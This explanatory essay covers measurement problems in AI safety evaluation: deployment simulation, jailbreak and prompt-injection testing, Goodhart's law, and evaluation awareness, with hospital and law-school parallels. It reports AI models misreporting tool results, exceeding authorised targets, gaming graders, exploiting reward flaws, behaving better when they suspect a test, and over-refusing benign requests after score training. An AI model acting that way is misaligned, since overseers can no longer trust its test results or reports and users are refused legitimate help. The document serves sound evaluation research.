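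Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test with a similar name, used a stronger filter that rejected questions models answered correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that about 13,000 of 70,000 submissions stumped the models. The best score was 8.3% at launch and 48.4% in February 2026. The starting score was low partly because the filter had removed questions the models could answer, so the rise doesn't show a sixfold gain in knowledge.

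### When users change what they ask

After a model is released, its prompts come from users, who may change what they ask based on how it behaves. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for predictions that affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

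In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings, *Z* for a case, ℓ for the loss (the size of the model's mistake on that case) and 𝒟(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once the model is in use. The expected loss is then

performative risk = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from 𝒟(θ)

An ordinary test draws *Z* from a fixed distribution, so θ affects the result only through the model's mistakes. When the test prompts depend on the system, θ also affects which cases the test includes.

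The same idea applies to a chatbot's refusal rate. Suppose a company improves its model, and most people who had been sending harmful requests give up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90 of 100 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Benign requests refused | 18 of 900 (2%) | 10 of 980 (1.0%) |
| All requests refused | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| All requests refused, old mix | 10.8% | 10.4% |

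The last row is standardised, which means that it applies each version's refusal rates to one fixed mix of requests:

standardised rate = Σ (share of each kind of request in the fixed mix) × (refusal rate for that kind)

With the old mix of requests, the new version's rate would be 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 1.02% = 10.4%. The observed rate fell by 7.9 points, of which only 0.4 came from the change in the model's behaviour on the old mix and 7.5 came from the change in what people asked.

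Standardising removes the effect of the mix of requests, but the refusal rate is still flawed because it falls for a version that is better on both kinds of request. The share of requests handled wrongly is more useful, and it drops from 2.8% to 1.4% on the old mix.

The result also depends on which mix the testers choose. On the new mix, the old version would refuse 3.8% of requests and the new one 2.9%, a difference of 0.9 points instead of 0.4. A school and a security company choosing a model might each want a mix that resembles their own users' requests.

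The calculation assumes that the harmful requests before and after the change were equally hard to recognise. If the people who asked most plainly gave up, the remaining 20 requests are harder to recognise than the earlier 100, and 95% understates the improvement. If some people learned to disguise their requests so well that the testers counted them as benign, the new version looks better than it is. Dividing requests more finely by topic, language or wording can help, but only when each group has enough cases in both periods. Even without dividing them, 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 76% and 99%.

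The unadjusted numbers still matter for measuring how much harm the product does. The old version answered 10 harmful requests in every 1,000 and the new one answered 1. The new version would have answered 5 on the old mix of requests, so slightly more than half of the fall came from better behaviour and the rest from a change in requests. But the people who stopped using the product may have taken their requests to another one.

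Users may also have taken risky requests to another model from the same company. OpenAI lets ChatGPT and Codex users whose prompts run into GPT-5.6's safeguards retry them on less capable models. This helps legitimate users, but it could also make risky requests a larger share of what the other models receive, and so raise their refusal or violation rates even if the models behave as before.

### Estimates from earlier traffic

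Before release, a developer has no user requests to the new model, but does have requests to the old one. Williams and colleagues use these in a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of users' messages, each with the preceding conversation, and discard the old model's next reply. The new model writes a replacement, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to misreporting a tool's results. The method is a detailed form of standardisation because it uses the same conversations for both models, rather than just the same proportions of two broad kinds of request.

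The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes.

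Deployment simulation got the direction right for 12 of the 13 large changes described above, and the Production Benchmarks did so for seven. Both methods missed the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the benchmarks nine, so neither was much better than chance.

Across the releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, a forecast of no change could also produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. It was more useful when rates changed substantially, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

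The simulation's accuracy varied widely between categories. GPT-5.2 had misreported tool results in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 207. For replies in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the error came from changes in the conversations. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own period of use and from GPT-5.2's period, and compared the rates. The model was the same both times, so any difference beyond chance came from the conversations. They also compared GPT-5.4's rate on the conversations from its own period with its rate in actual use, which shows the error from simulating the product imperfectly, for example with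 different tools.

The largest forecasting errors came mostly from the imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is much smaller than a factor of 21, but still large compared with most changes in forbidden content between releases, since 23 of the 27 were by a factor of about 2.5 or less.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the change in conversations the new model caused, because news, school terms and new features also affect what people ask. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues think sampling only the most recent conversations might have been better.

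The method also can't fully capture how users would have answered the new model. Suppose an old model refuses 100 risky requests, and a new one gives each of them a vague but harmless answer. A simulation of only the next reply would find no violations. In real use, 40 of those users might ask for the missing details, and the model might give them to 10. The old traffic contains hardly any conversations like these because the old model's refusals ended them. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates didn't improve meaningfully. This suggests that the effect was small for these fairly similar models, but the researchers warn against assuming the same for a model with very different abilities.

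OpenAI also tests longer conversations, in which a simulated user responds to each of the model's replies. It reports the share of the model's messages that follow its safety policies. Like an agent's violations per step, this score can improve just because the conversation is longer. One violation gives a score of 80% if the model sends 5 messages and 95% if it sends 20.

OpenAI now includes traffic-based forecasts in its system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed conversations with GPT-5.5 and forecast about the same overall amount of forbidden content as for GPT-5.5. To cancel out simulation errors, it compared the results with a simulation of GPT-5.5 on the same traffic. Two changes were statistically significant. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The significance threshold was 0.1, with no correction for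 the number of categories, so with ten categories the test would flag one on average even if nothing had changed. On the Production Benchmarks, by contrast, the GPT-5.6 models differed notably from their predecessors only on gore.

OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Forecasts are easier to trust if the developer keeps the old procedure running long enough to compare them with the outcomes.

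Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, but they can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. They had some predictive value even though the conversations were years old and written for much weaker models.

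Agents are harder to test this way because each action affects what they see next. An agent that deletes a file gets different results from its next search than one that leaves it alone. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of tool calls, giving it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and records of similar calls. When a model had to choose which of two continuations was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulator didn't have those aids, the figure was 11.6%. The original run becomes less helpful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's.

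Randomly sampled traffic is also a poor way to find rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. So developers still need tests built from known failures and deliberate attacks, even though those tests can't show how common a failure is.

### Attackers who adapt to the model

Testers can measure resistance to attack with a fixed set of prompts, chosen without looking at how any of the compared models respond. They can also use a transferred set of attacks, developed against one model and then tried on others. Or they can run an adaptive test, in which an attacker develops new prompts for each model and changes them in response to its replies.

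In this made-up example, a new model is harder to attack than an old one. In the adaptive tests, each try has an independent 2% chance of success against the old model and a 1% chance against the new one.

| Test | Attack success, old model | Attack success, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 10% | 5% |
| Attacks that worked on the old model | 100% | 20% |
| Attacks that worked on the new model | 40% | 100% |
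| Adaptive, 50 tries per goal on each model | 64% | 39% |
| Adaptive, 50 tries on the old model and 150 on the new | 64% | 78% |

The fixed set and the adaptive test with equal effort both rank the models correctly. The first transferred set exaggerates the new model's improvement, and the second makes the new model look worse than the old one. The last row also ranks the new model lower, because the testers put three times as much effort into breaking it.

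Fixed sets of test prompts are easy to repeat, but models soon resist nearly everything in them. In one test, OpenAI hid known attacks in the results a model gets from its tools, a form of prompt injection. OpenAI reports that the share of attacks resisted rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 100% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a second test, with stronger attacks in search results and function calls, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0%, so the 100% score applies only to the attacks in the first test. OpenAI has since retired both tests because recent models score too close to the maximum.

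A set of test prompts can be both fixed and transferred, like the attacks on past GPT models that OpenAI also ran on GPT-6 Astra. Half of them came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. The separate attacker is a good check on whether Astra learned to resist only the attacks in its training, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from developing attacks against older models. To estimate that bias, OpenAI could develop a third group of attacks against Astra with the same effort and also run them on the older models.

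Adaptive tests most closely imitate a determined attacker. In OpenAI's test against persistent attackers, the attacker can probe a model over several turns and change its approach. Astra did better than earlier models even though the attackers were quite different from those used in training. This result is stronger evidence than the fixed test that Astra's resistance extends to new attacks.

The models in an adaptive test don't face the same prompts, so the comparison depends on giving each attacker the same resources, including number of attempts, conversation length, computing time and knowledge of the safeguards. Even then, an automated attacker trained mainly on one company's models may be better at attacking those models than a rival's, so testers should use several attackers with different backgrounds and report each one's results.

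Testing effort often rises from one release to the next. OpenAI says that its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 was more intensive than for any earlier model, and that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks that work across many requests. This is good practice for finding weaknesses, but the number of jailbreaks found can't be compared with the number for an earlier release, because a longer search will usually find more, even in a safer model.

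OpenAI also expects the results to vary more as the number of attempts grows, because both the model and the grader have to be robust to every attempt.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by reporting how many tries an attack needs instead of whether it eventually succeeds. In the example, the attacker has an even chance of success after about 35 tries on the old model and 69 on the new one. Testing the new model for longer would make its figure more precise without making the model look worse. If testers stop after 50 tries, they should report any goals the attacker hasn't achieved as needing more than 50 tries, instead of counting them as impossible.

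## Developers and models that respond to being measured

Developers, like users and attackers, adapt to evaluations by working on the tests that customers and regulators look at. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Psychologists call a change in behaviour caused by being measured "reactivity". In its best-known form, the Hawthorne effect, people behave differently because they know researchers are watching. They may also guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly.

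### Law schools and their rankings

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the yearly rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. A school's rank came from a weighted sum of figures such as its students' admission-test scores, its graduates' employment and its reputation among academics and practising lawyers. Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms by which the rankings changed the schools.

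One mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a ranking helps to create the differences it reports. A law school that drops a few places for trivial reasons may attract weaker applicants the next year, and their lower test scores then push it down further. Past ranks also affect the reputation survey, because respondents know little about most of the schools and may rely on the last ranking. The other mechanism is commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into amounts on one scale. A school that trains public defenders for its own region and a school that trains corporate lawyers end up on the same list, and qualities outside the formula get less attention.

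The evidence came largely from interviews with people who worked at the schools. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs. Some schools put applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the formula then left out, and some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates. Espeland wrote in 2016 that schools commonly broke their rank into its components and set targets for the ones they could most easily control.

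The part-time programmes changed which students counted, and the temporary jobs changed who passed as employed. Similarly, a model's refusals can change which cases count towards a safety rate, and a lenient judge can change which ones pass as safe. The interviews are good evidence that the rankings changed what schools did, but weaker evidence that legal education got worse, because nobody had a separate measure of its quality.

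### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is stronger than either claim, because Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell described an effect that grows with use.

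Training a model on a refusal score can produce both effects. Suppose the model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above a cutoff *t*. Scores for benign requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful requests follow the same distribution shifted up by *d*. The gap *d* measures the model's judgment, since a larger gap makes the two kinds of request easier to tell apart. Then

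share of harmful requests refused = Φ(*d* − *t*)

share of benign requests refused = Φ(−*t*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

| | *d* | *t* | Harmful refused | Benign refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |
| Trained, lower cutoff | 2 | 0 | 98% | 50% | 0.48 |
| Trained, better judgment | 3 | 1 | 98% | 16% | 0.82 |

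A developer who rewards only refusals of harmful requests gives the same score to a model that lowered its cutoff for refusing and a model that improved its judgment. Lowering the cutoff is probably easier to learn, because the model only has to refuse more requests of every kind. Among models with the same cutoff, a higher score indicated better judgment, but training on the score makes it a less reliable sign, as Goodhart's law predicts. Campbell's law also covers the damage to the model with the lower cutoff, which now refuses half of all benign requests. The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 looks like a lower cutoff, although a new filter may have caused it.

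OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives figures for a score that developers could raise by making answers longer without making them more helpful. HealthBench, a test of how well and how safely models answer medical questions, can reward long answers because they have more chances to meet the grader's criteria. Of the eight models listed, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score (64.2) and the longest answers, at 4,222 characters on average. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-5.1's score to 50.9, the lowest of the eight. These figures don't show that anyone lengthened the answers to gain points. The deduction can also penalize useful advice. If 500 extra characters of it earned two points, adding them would lower the adjusted score by about one, so the adjusted score can fail the right-direction condition.

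The rewards used in training are measurements too, and a stronger model may find flaws in them that a weaker one missed. Anthropic found that around half of the environments it used to train models to operate a computer either rewarded cheating or left an accessible way to cheat. Older models had not found these flaws. Anthropic removed the flawed environments until it could improve them.

Developers also fix failures that have become public and then test for them. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In OpenAI's much broader simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour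 as Sol. The two tests measure different things, but the halving is probably a better guide to Astra's general improvement than the fall to zero, because OpenAI already knew about the failure that the first test measured. OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

None of these cases isolates the effect of preparing a model for a safety benchmark. The closest experiment is by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who studied models that had learned during training how evaluations are designed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that such knowledge may improve a model's safety scores, even if the model never mentions being tested. This could happen without the developer intending it, because training data can easily include published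 descriptions of tests.

### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers look for it in what a model writes unprompted, in its answers to direct questions and in its internal activity.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can search that text for remarks about being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples from Astra at high reasoning effort.

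Counts of how often a model remarks on being tested depend on which remarks the searcher includes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates general mentions of testing from statements that the model suspects or believes it is in a safety evaluation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made statements of the second kind infrequently. OpenAI's broader category, "verbalised metagaming", covers any written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI reserves the term "oversight gaming" for when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

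Testers can show a model a transcript and ask it directly whether the transcript came from a test or from real use. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 and also searched its reasoning for two kinds of remark.

| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as tests | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
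| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, to recognize tests. Weaker models seem to do the same. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models using AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers varied the prompts' format and purpose separately, the best result fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well before did no better than chance.

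Asking a model about a transcript measures whether it can recognise a test, not whether it did so at the time, and the question itself may prompt the suspicion. The results can differ widely from those obtained by counting how often a model mentions a test spontaneously. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's results for two successive Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share of runs in which the model spontaneously mentioned a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

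If the models answered the direct question accurately and all their spontaneous mentions were correct, Opus 4.5 mentioned about 88% of the tests it recognised and Opus 4.6 about 5%. A rate based on spontaneous mentions therefore also changes with the system it measures. This rate fell by almost four fifths from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while the ability to recognise tests more than tripled. The same problem could arise with Astra, since OpenAI found it better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning shows.

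Researchers hope to avoid this problem by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activity to separate test-like from use-like text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a usable signal in all six open models examined, with a best AUROC above 0.7 in each. In the OLMo family, the signal was present before any instruction training, grew during supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then stayed stable. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that OLMo 3 models mentioned tests much more often after a later stage of reinforcement learning. Together, the results suggest that a model can begin to mention tests more often without becoming much better at recognising them, though the two studies used different methods.

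Donnelly and colleagues tested whether methods that read a model's internal activity can detect evaluation awareness on individual prompts. To have a visible marker to check the methods against, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a technique that translates internal activity into words, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. None consistently beat chance at predicting the section sign.

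This discouraging result may not apply fully to safety tests. With a system prompt that reminded it of its marking rule, the model marked 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5.0% of the harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The sign therefore mostly tracks exam-style questions. The researchers also built the detectors on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, which may have made detection harder.

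### How much awareness changes behaviour

Researchers can estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affects violations by adding that awareness, removing it or changing how real a case looks. According to Hobbhahn, adding awareness lowers the rate of covert misbehaviour and removing it raises the rate. Anthropic ran a related experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. Hobbhahn reports that suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

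Steering a model's awareness of being tested may also affect other things, so a change in behavior doesn't establish that awareness caused it. Feng and colleagues tested this by intervening on the 5,000 internal units most strongly linked to statements about being tested. In their main experiments, such statements had appeared in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, and the intervention reduced this to at most 1.4%. In the open model QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in runs where the model would not have mentioned a test. The written statements accounted for only 4% to 10% of the decrease. When the researchers repeated the intervention while protecting the part of the model's internal activity that drives refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned.

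So about half of the drop came from disturbing refusal directly. A developer who attributed all of it to awareness would overestimate how much worse the model behaves outside tests. Knecht and colleagues, whom Donnelly and colleagues cite, added and removed the written remarks in open reasoning models and found small effects at most, though a suspicion that the model doesn't state could have a larger effect.

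Changing the prompt is simpler, but the results are harder to interpret than they look. Nayan and colleagues gave one small model 2,587 pairs of prompts that described the same task as either real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% in the hypothetical version. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because the model replaced most of the lost refusals with ambiguous answers. A reader who saw only the refusal rate would infer a larger loss of safety than the compliance rate supports.

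Nayan and colleagues also sent harmful requests to 35 models with different introductions. Average compliance was 18.0% with no introduction, 12.2% when the prompt called the situation real and 13.2% when it said a grader would assess the answer. Both introductions reduced compliance by nearly the same amount, whereas models that behaved well only for graders should have complied clearly more often in the "real" version. Nayan and colleagues say benchmark scores overstate how safe models are in use, but this comparison doesn't support that for the average model. Telling a model that a situation is real may also make it suspicious, since real users seldom say so.

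Awareness of being tested can also make a model refuse less often. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models reason about tests in several ways, with different consequences, and that treating a prompt as a test of ability predicts compliance. A model that thinks a dangerous question is only an exam question may answer it in the test and refuse it in real use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that metagaming rose over successive versions in OpenAI's o3 line, while deliberate choices against the stated grader stayed rare. Those choices were markedly more common in GPT-5.5 when the instructions about the grader were in the user's message. Readers therefore can't tell from a higher awareness rate whether to adjust the safety score up or down.

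### Errors in both directions

Let *s* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, *x* its violation rate in those runs and *y* its violation rate in the rest. Then

test score = *s* × *x* + (1 − *s*) × *y*

If the model rarely suspects a test in real use and the test cases are otherwise typical, its violation rate in use is about *y*. The test's error is then *s* × (*x* − *y*). When suspicion improves behaviour, the error is negative and the model looks safer than it is.

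| | Suspects a test | Violations when suspicious | Violations otherwise | Test score | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10% | 1% | 5% | 4.6% | 5% |
| Version 2 | 80% | 1% | 6% | 2.0% | 6% |
| Version 3 | 80% | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 4% |
| Version 2, more realistic test | 10% | 1% | 6% | 5.5% | 6% |

Version 2 has a higher violation rate than version 1 in real use, but less than half version 1's rate in the test, because it recognises most of the tests. Version 3 behaves the same whether or not it detects signs of a test. Its violation rate is a third lower than version 2's in real use but twice as high in the test. A developer who compares only the test results might reject version 3, even though it is safer than version 2.

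This failure of the right-direction condition is easy to miss because version 3 does break more rules during the test. The metric fails as a measure of rule-breaking in real use. The last row shows another false alarm: version 2's violation rate nearly triples under a more realistic test, although the model hasn't changed.

If suspicion makes a model more willing to break rules, the error reverses and the model looks worse than it is. A model with a violation rate of 10% when it suspects a test and 6% otherwise would score 9.2% if it recognised 80% of the tests.

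The size of the error is hard to estimate from the test runs alone. Testers could compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but the most artificial scenarios may also offer the strongest temptations, which could account for some of the difference. Comparing runs of the same scenario reduces this problem. Discarding every run that mentions a test would again base the rate on a selected subset of runs, and it would keep runs in which the model suspected a test but didn't say so. For Opus 4.6, it would remove 2.3% of runs from a set in which the model could identify 45.5% as tests if asked.

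### Realistic cases, held-out tests and comparison with use

Replaying real conversations removes most of the features that reveal a test to the model. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue conversations from the period when it was in use, all three measures of its awareness of being tested were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Replays can also reproduce ordinary violation rates fairly well, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 in OpenAI's later check with GPT-5.5. But testers still have to invent cases for rare, high-stakes situations.

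*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. A simulated company with thousands of authentic-looking emails may still look like a test if one of them gives the model an obvious opportunity for blackmail. The study also found that removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the awareness, so testers should check their wording before adding more detail.

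Testers need to rerun older models on a more realistic test, just as they do on a refreshed one. In the made-up example, version 1 would score about 4.6% on the new test and version 2 would score 5.5%, which puts them in the right order. Testers also need to update the awareness rates, because stronger models will probably notice details that older ones missed.

A held-out test is one that the developer doesn't use in training. It protects against a model learning the answers, and for this reason OpenAI identifies which of its alignment evaluations it built after training Astra. A model can still recognise a held-out test as a test. Williams and colleagues included both private and public tests, and GPT-5.2 classified nearly all of both kinds as tests.

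A test also stops being fully held out once a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 candidate versions all have a true violation rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 500 cases. The standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the lowest measured rate among the 20 will average about 3.2% by chance alone. The developer can get an unbiased estimate by running the chosen version once on fresh cases, but that uses up another set of secret cases.

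Comparing a test with real use is the most direct check. The developer applies the same judge to both, as Williams and colleagues did, and sees whether the test predicted the later rate. The developer can't attribute all of a gap between the two to the model's awareness of being tested, because the prompts, tools and users also differ. Even in real use, GPT-5.2 classified about one conversation in 19 as a test, often because a user was informally trying out the model or wanted help with a school assignment. For the most serious violations, such as an agent attacking another company's systems, a developer can't responsibly wait for failures in real use to find out whether the test was right.

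## Hospitals, crime statistics and self-driving cars

Companies have measured language models in everyday use for only a few years. Hospitals and police forces have published figures on their own performance for much longer, and researchers who checked those figures against other evidence have found that the numbers can get worse when an organisation looks harder for problems.

### Blood clots after surgery

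Surgery raises the risk of blood clots in the deep veins, usually in the legs. A clot can break loose, lodge in the lungs and kill the patient. Doctors call both conditions venous thromboembolism, and hospitals can prevent many cases with blood-thinning drugs. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) developed an indicator called PSI 12, which uses billing codes to count the surgical patients who had a clot.

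A blood clot appears in the billing records only if the hospital finds it, which usually takes a scan. If one hospital scans patients at the first sign of a swollen leg and another waits, the first will record more clots even if patients at both hospitals have the same number. This is called surveillance bias: the recorded rate of an event is higher because someone looked harder for it.

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, tested for this bias using claims to Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. The claims covered 954,926 discharges from 2,786 hospitals after 11 kinds of major operation. The researchers divided the hospitals into quarters by how often each scanned for clots. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

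| | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 discharges | 32 | 167 |
| Clots recorded per 1,000 discharges | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Clots recorded per 100 scans | 16 | 8 |

Having more clots could also lead a hospital to scan more, because more of its patients would have symptoms. If that were the whole explanation, a scan should have been about as likely to find a clot in either group. But scans were only half as likely to find one in the hospitals that scanned most, which suggests that those hospitals scanned on weaker suspicion.

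Bilimoria and colleagues also scored hospitals on their size and on signs of quality such as accreditations. The top quarter followed the rules on preventive treatment slightly more often than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), yet had more recorded clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). If treatment halves the risk of a clot, an extra 2.2 points of compliance should lower the rate by only about 2%, from 4.8 to 4.7, so something else must explain the gap. Scanning may not account for all of it, because large hospitals often take sicker patients and billing data adjust for that only crudely.

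Critics made the same complaint about the billing data, so Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates based on clinical data*, using more detailed clinical records from 208 hospitals. The share of patients with a clot within 30 days was 1.13% in the quarter of hospitals that scanned least and 1.92% in the quarter that scanned most, or 1.7 times as high. The ratio in the billing data was 2.7, so weak data may have exaggerated the first result, although the two studies also covered different hospitals and patients. No other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with the clot rate.

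A hospital that improves its care could therefore score worse. Healio (2013) quotes the researchers' example of a hospital that works on prevention and so becomes more alert to clots, finds more of them and "becomes an even worse performer". Suppose a hospital in the lowest quarter halves its true number of clots but starts scanning like one in the highest. If scanning explains the whole gap in the table, its recorded rate rises from 5.0 to 6.8 per 1,000 (half the highest quarter's 13.5), so the measure fails the right-direction condition.

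Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015), in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure*, asked how often PSI 12 might misclassify hospitals for this reason. In a made-up example, hospitals A and B each perform 1,000 operations. Hospital A has 20 clots and finds 8 of them, while Hospital B has 12 and finds 11. An insurer that penalises any hospital with more than 10 recorded clots would penalise only B, even though B had fewer clots.

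### What happened to the clot measure

Adjusting the clot rate for the number of scans would be risky. It would help hospitals that scan out of caution, but it would also make hospitals look better when they scan a lot because many of their patients have clots.

Bilimoria preferred process measures, which record whether patients received the right care rather than how they fared afterward. According to *What do you do when evidence changes?*, the existing measure covered only the 24 hours around an operation, and Bilimoria wanted a fuller version. A process measure doesn't depend on how hard anyone looks for clots, but it can reward too much treatment. If it ignores patients' risk, a hospital that gives everyone blood thinners will score 100%, just as a model that refuses everything does on a list of harmful requests.

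*Venous thromboembolism performance measurement in the United States* (Braun, Kolbusz and colleagues, 2024) warns that such measures may push hospitals to treat low-risk patients, who can then bleed. Staff can also improve the score after a patient has gone home by recording a reason for withholding treatment. Edwin Livingston, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, raised the problem of needless treatment in 2013. MDedge's *VTE rate not an accurate measure of hospital quality* reports that he suggested reconsidering or curtailing the publication of clot rates, partly because few hospitals have enough patients to show whether prevention is working.

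AHRQ kept PSI 12 despite the criticism and was still maintaining it in August 2025, the date of its *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2025). Braun and colleagues list PSI 12 as part of a composite measure and say that Medicare's performance-based payment schemes use indicators of this kind.

In July 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, adopted another clot measure, which uses data from hospitals' electronic records (CMS, 2026). *Measure Justification Form* (White, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2021) describes an early design. A case counts when a patient has a scan after surgery and, typically, a treatment dose of a blood thinner within the next 24 hours. Because electronic records include times, the measure can exclude clots from before the operation, which billing codes can't reliably do. But a hospital that doesn't scan patients still records no cases,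 so the surveillance bias remains.

Changing the method will also disrupt the trend. White and colleagues cite a test at Henry Ford Hospital, where a similar method detected 84% of clots and a modified PSI 12 detected 38%. If those figures held elsewhere, a hospital that switched methods would record about twice as many clots with no change in its patients.

CMS has attached weaker consequences to the new measure, at least at first. The measure belongs to a programme that cuts a hospital's payments for failing to submit data, not for having a high clot rate. That weakens the incentive to stop looking for clots, which may have been stronger under PSI 12. AHRQ estimates that clots after surgery fell by 17% between 2014 and 2017, and partly credits financial incentives and public reporting. Those pressures could have improved prevention, discouraged scanning or done both, and the number of recorded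 clots doesn't show which.

Scanning a random sample of patients at every hospital, with or without symptoms, would remove the bias, but it would be expensive, and doctors would treat some small clots that would never have caused harm.

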